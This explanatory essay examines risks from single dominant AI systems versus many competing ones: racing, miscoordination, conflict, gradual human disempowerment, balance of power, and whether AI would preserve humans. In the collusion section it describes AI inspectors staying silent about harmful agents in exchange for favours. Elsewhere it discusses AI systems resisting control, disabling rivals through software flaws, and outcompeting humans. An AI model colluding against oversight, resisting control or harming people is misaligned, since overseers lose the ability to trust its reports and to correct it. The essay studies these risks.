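| This system tests carefully | 10 | −1 |
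| This system rushes | 15 | 4 |

Each system does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 4. If both had tested carefully, each would have got 10. A single decision-maker in charge of both would choose careful testing, because it would suffer all the harm from any accident. In a mathematical model of competition to build advanced AI, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that adding more teams can increase the risk of disaster.

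A singleton could also prevent fights that start from misjudgement. Suppose two systems dispute some territory, and each believes it has a 60% chance of winning it all. If fighting would do each of them damage worth 5% of the territory, each will refuse any share below 55%. Together they demand 110%, so they can't reach a deal, even though splitting the territory evenly would leave both better off than fighting.

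A singleton has no rivals to correct it, so if it has bad aims or makes a catastrophic mistake, its stability makes the damage last. A cruel dictatorship that nobody can overthrow is stable in this sense. People would therefore need to be very confident in a singleton before they gave it power.

An AI singleton might not act as one system either. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can easily duplicate AI systems and spread the cost of training over millions of copies. Copies with different tasks and memories could still interfere with one another.

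### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues identify three ways in which groups of AI agents fail, depending on what the agents' goals are and whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two self-driving cars both want to avoid a crash but swerve to the same side |
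| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two countries' military systems escalate a border incident |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them to compete | Sellers' pricing programs keep prices high |

Perfectly aligning each AI system with its owner would not be enough to make a world of many systems peaceful. If two countries are enemies, an AI that faithfully serves one may attack the other.

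Collusion could undermine the proposal to have AI systems check one another. An AI inspector might gain more by staying silent in return for a favour than by reporting a harmful agent. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a danger for safety schemes that set AI systems against each other. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating, charging more than the competitive price.

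Diversity probably affects miscoordination, conflict and collusion differently. Copies of one model are likely to follow the same conventions, which should reduce miscoordination, but they may also find it easier to collude. Systems with very different goals may be less likely to collude but more likely to fight. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing AI systems together as well as separately, partly because separate tests can't reveal these problems.

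### Losing influence without a takeover

Each danger discussed so far involves an AI system doing something clearly harmful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Economies, states and cultures now depend on people. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have some reason to look after people's interests. If AI systems do most of the work, much less money will go to workers, and a government that taxes AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

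Companies may hand over control even if their managers would prefer not to. Suppose 90 of 100 equally large companies keep people in charge and grow by 2% a year, while the other 10 give control to AI systems and grow by 10% a year. The AI-run companies produce 52% of all output after 30 years and 83% after 50. AI then controls most of the economy, even though none of the 90 companies changed its policy and no AI system attacked anyone.

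Using many different AI models would not prevent this. Even if the ten companies used ten models from ten developers, each company would still grow faster by relying less on people, so the different systems would respond to that pressure in the same way.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy, perhaps because they own shares or receive public payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet even basic needs.

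*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while companies still need people for some essential tasks, workers will keep some of their bargaining power. Voters could also tax AI-run companies before losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be easy, because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the remedy lies in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

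A single dominant system could stop the competition that drives this process, but it would help people only if it valued them. Otherwise, it could displace them faster than a market would.

### Power, attack and rules

A world of many AI systems would be safer if the systems had different values and flaws, so that they were unlikely to turn harmful together. They would also need enough shared interests to avoid constant conflict.

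Power has to stay balanced too. If five systems each control 20% of the world's computing power, any one that attacks the others faces opponents with four times as much combined. But if one system's resources grow by 20% a year and the others' by 10%, it will control more than half after about 16 years. If its resources double every year instead, this takes less than three years. The other systems would have to notice in time and act together, although each would prefer to leave the effort and risk to the others.

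Even an equal balance of power offers little protection if attack is much easier than defence. A system that finds a flaw in widely used software might disable its rivals before they can respond. If the rivals can repair the flaw quickly and restore their data, the attacker gains much less. People can make defence easier by investing in protections such as secure software and vaccines before they deploy more powerful systems.

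Rules can provide some of a singleton's benefits without putting one system in charge of everything. In the race example, a penalty of more than 5 for rushing makes careful testing the better choice, whatever the rival does. The penalty has to apply to both systems, because if it applies to only one, that system tests carefully and gets −1 while its rival rushes and gets 15.

Somebody must be strong enough to enforce common rules among AI systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom counts even a set of global norms as a singleton if it includes effective means of enforcement, so a world can have both many AI systems and a singleton. This may be the most stable arrangement, because the systems can check one another's mistakes while common rules limit their conflicts. But if one AI system takes over enforcement, the world again depends on that system.

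### Would an advanced AI keep humans for their diversity?

Another argument is that an advanced AI would protect people out of self-interest. If diverse systems last longer, an AI that plans to exist for a long time might want to keep humans around because they differ from it in their bodies, experience and ways of thinking.

Several people have given reasons for AI and humans to coexist that are narrower than a general benefit of diversity. In *Novacene* (2019), the scientist James Lovelock predicted that electronic life would preserve organic life because both need a cool planet, and living things help to cool it. Elon Musk said in 2023 that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, because they are an interesting part of it. In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2026), Giuffrida argues that intelligent systems will resist control, and that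 humans and AI should coordinate through shared incentives instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence would not need humans as workers or trading partners and would not choose to keep them as pets. Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason for doubt, since they expect institutions to serve people less well once those institutions no longer need people.

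Even if an AI wanted variety, it could create it without people by training new systems on different data, giving them different goals or letting them evolve separately. Suppose it already averages the estimates of 1,000 varied agents, whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1 with one another. The average has an error variance of about 0.101. If people's combined estimate has an independent error with a variance of 1, adding it with the best weight reduces the variance by about 9%. If people's typical error is ten times larger, the reduction is only 0.1%. People would be more useful to the AI if they knew things it couldn't learn in any other way, but better sensors and experiments might reduce that advantage.

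Usefulness doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Chickens are useful, and farmers keep billions of them, often in poor conditions. Seed banks preserve crop varieties by freezing a small sample of each, and an AI that valued human diversity might likewise keep a few thousand people or only their genetic data. Usefulness can also end, as it did for most horses and mules in the United States. Their number fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them.

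A benefit to a whole group may not motivate any of its members to provide it. Suppose 100 AI systems share the world, and one of them would have to use 1 unit of its resources to protect a human city. If the city makes the world more resilient, and this is worth 20 units split equally among the systems, each gains 0.2. No system would give up 1 unit to gain 0.2, even though the group would gain 19 overall.

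A singleton would receive all 20 units, so it would have more reason to protect the city than any of the 100 systems. The argument that AI would keep humans for their diversity is therefore stronger in a world with one dominant AI than with many. Even a singleton would have to be patient, because if it discounts the future by 5% a year, 20 units received after 100 years are worth only about 0.15 today, less than the cost of protecting the city. An AI that valued people for their own sake might protect them anyway, but giving it that value is part of the alignment problem.
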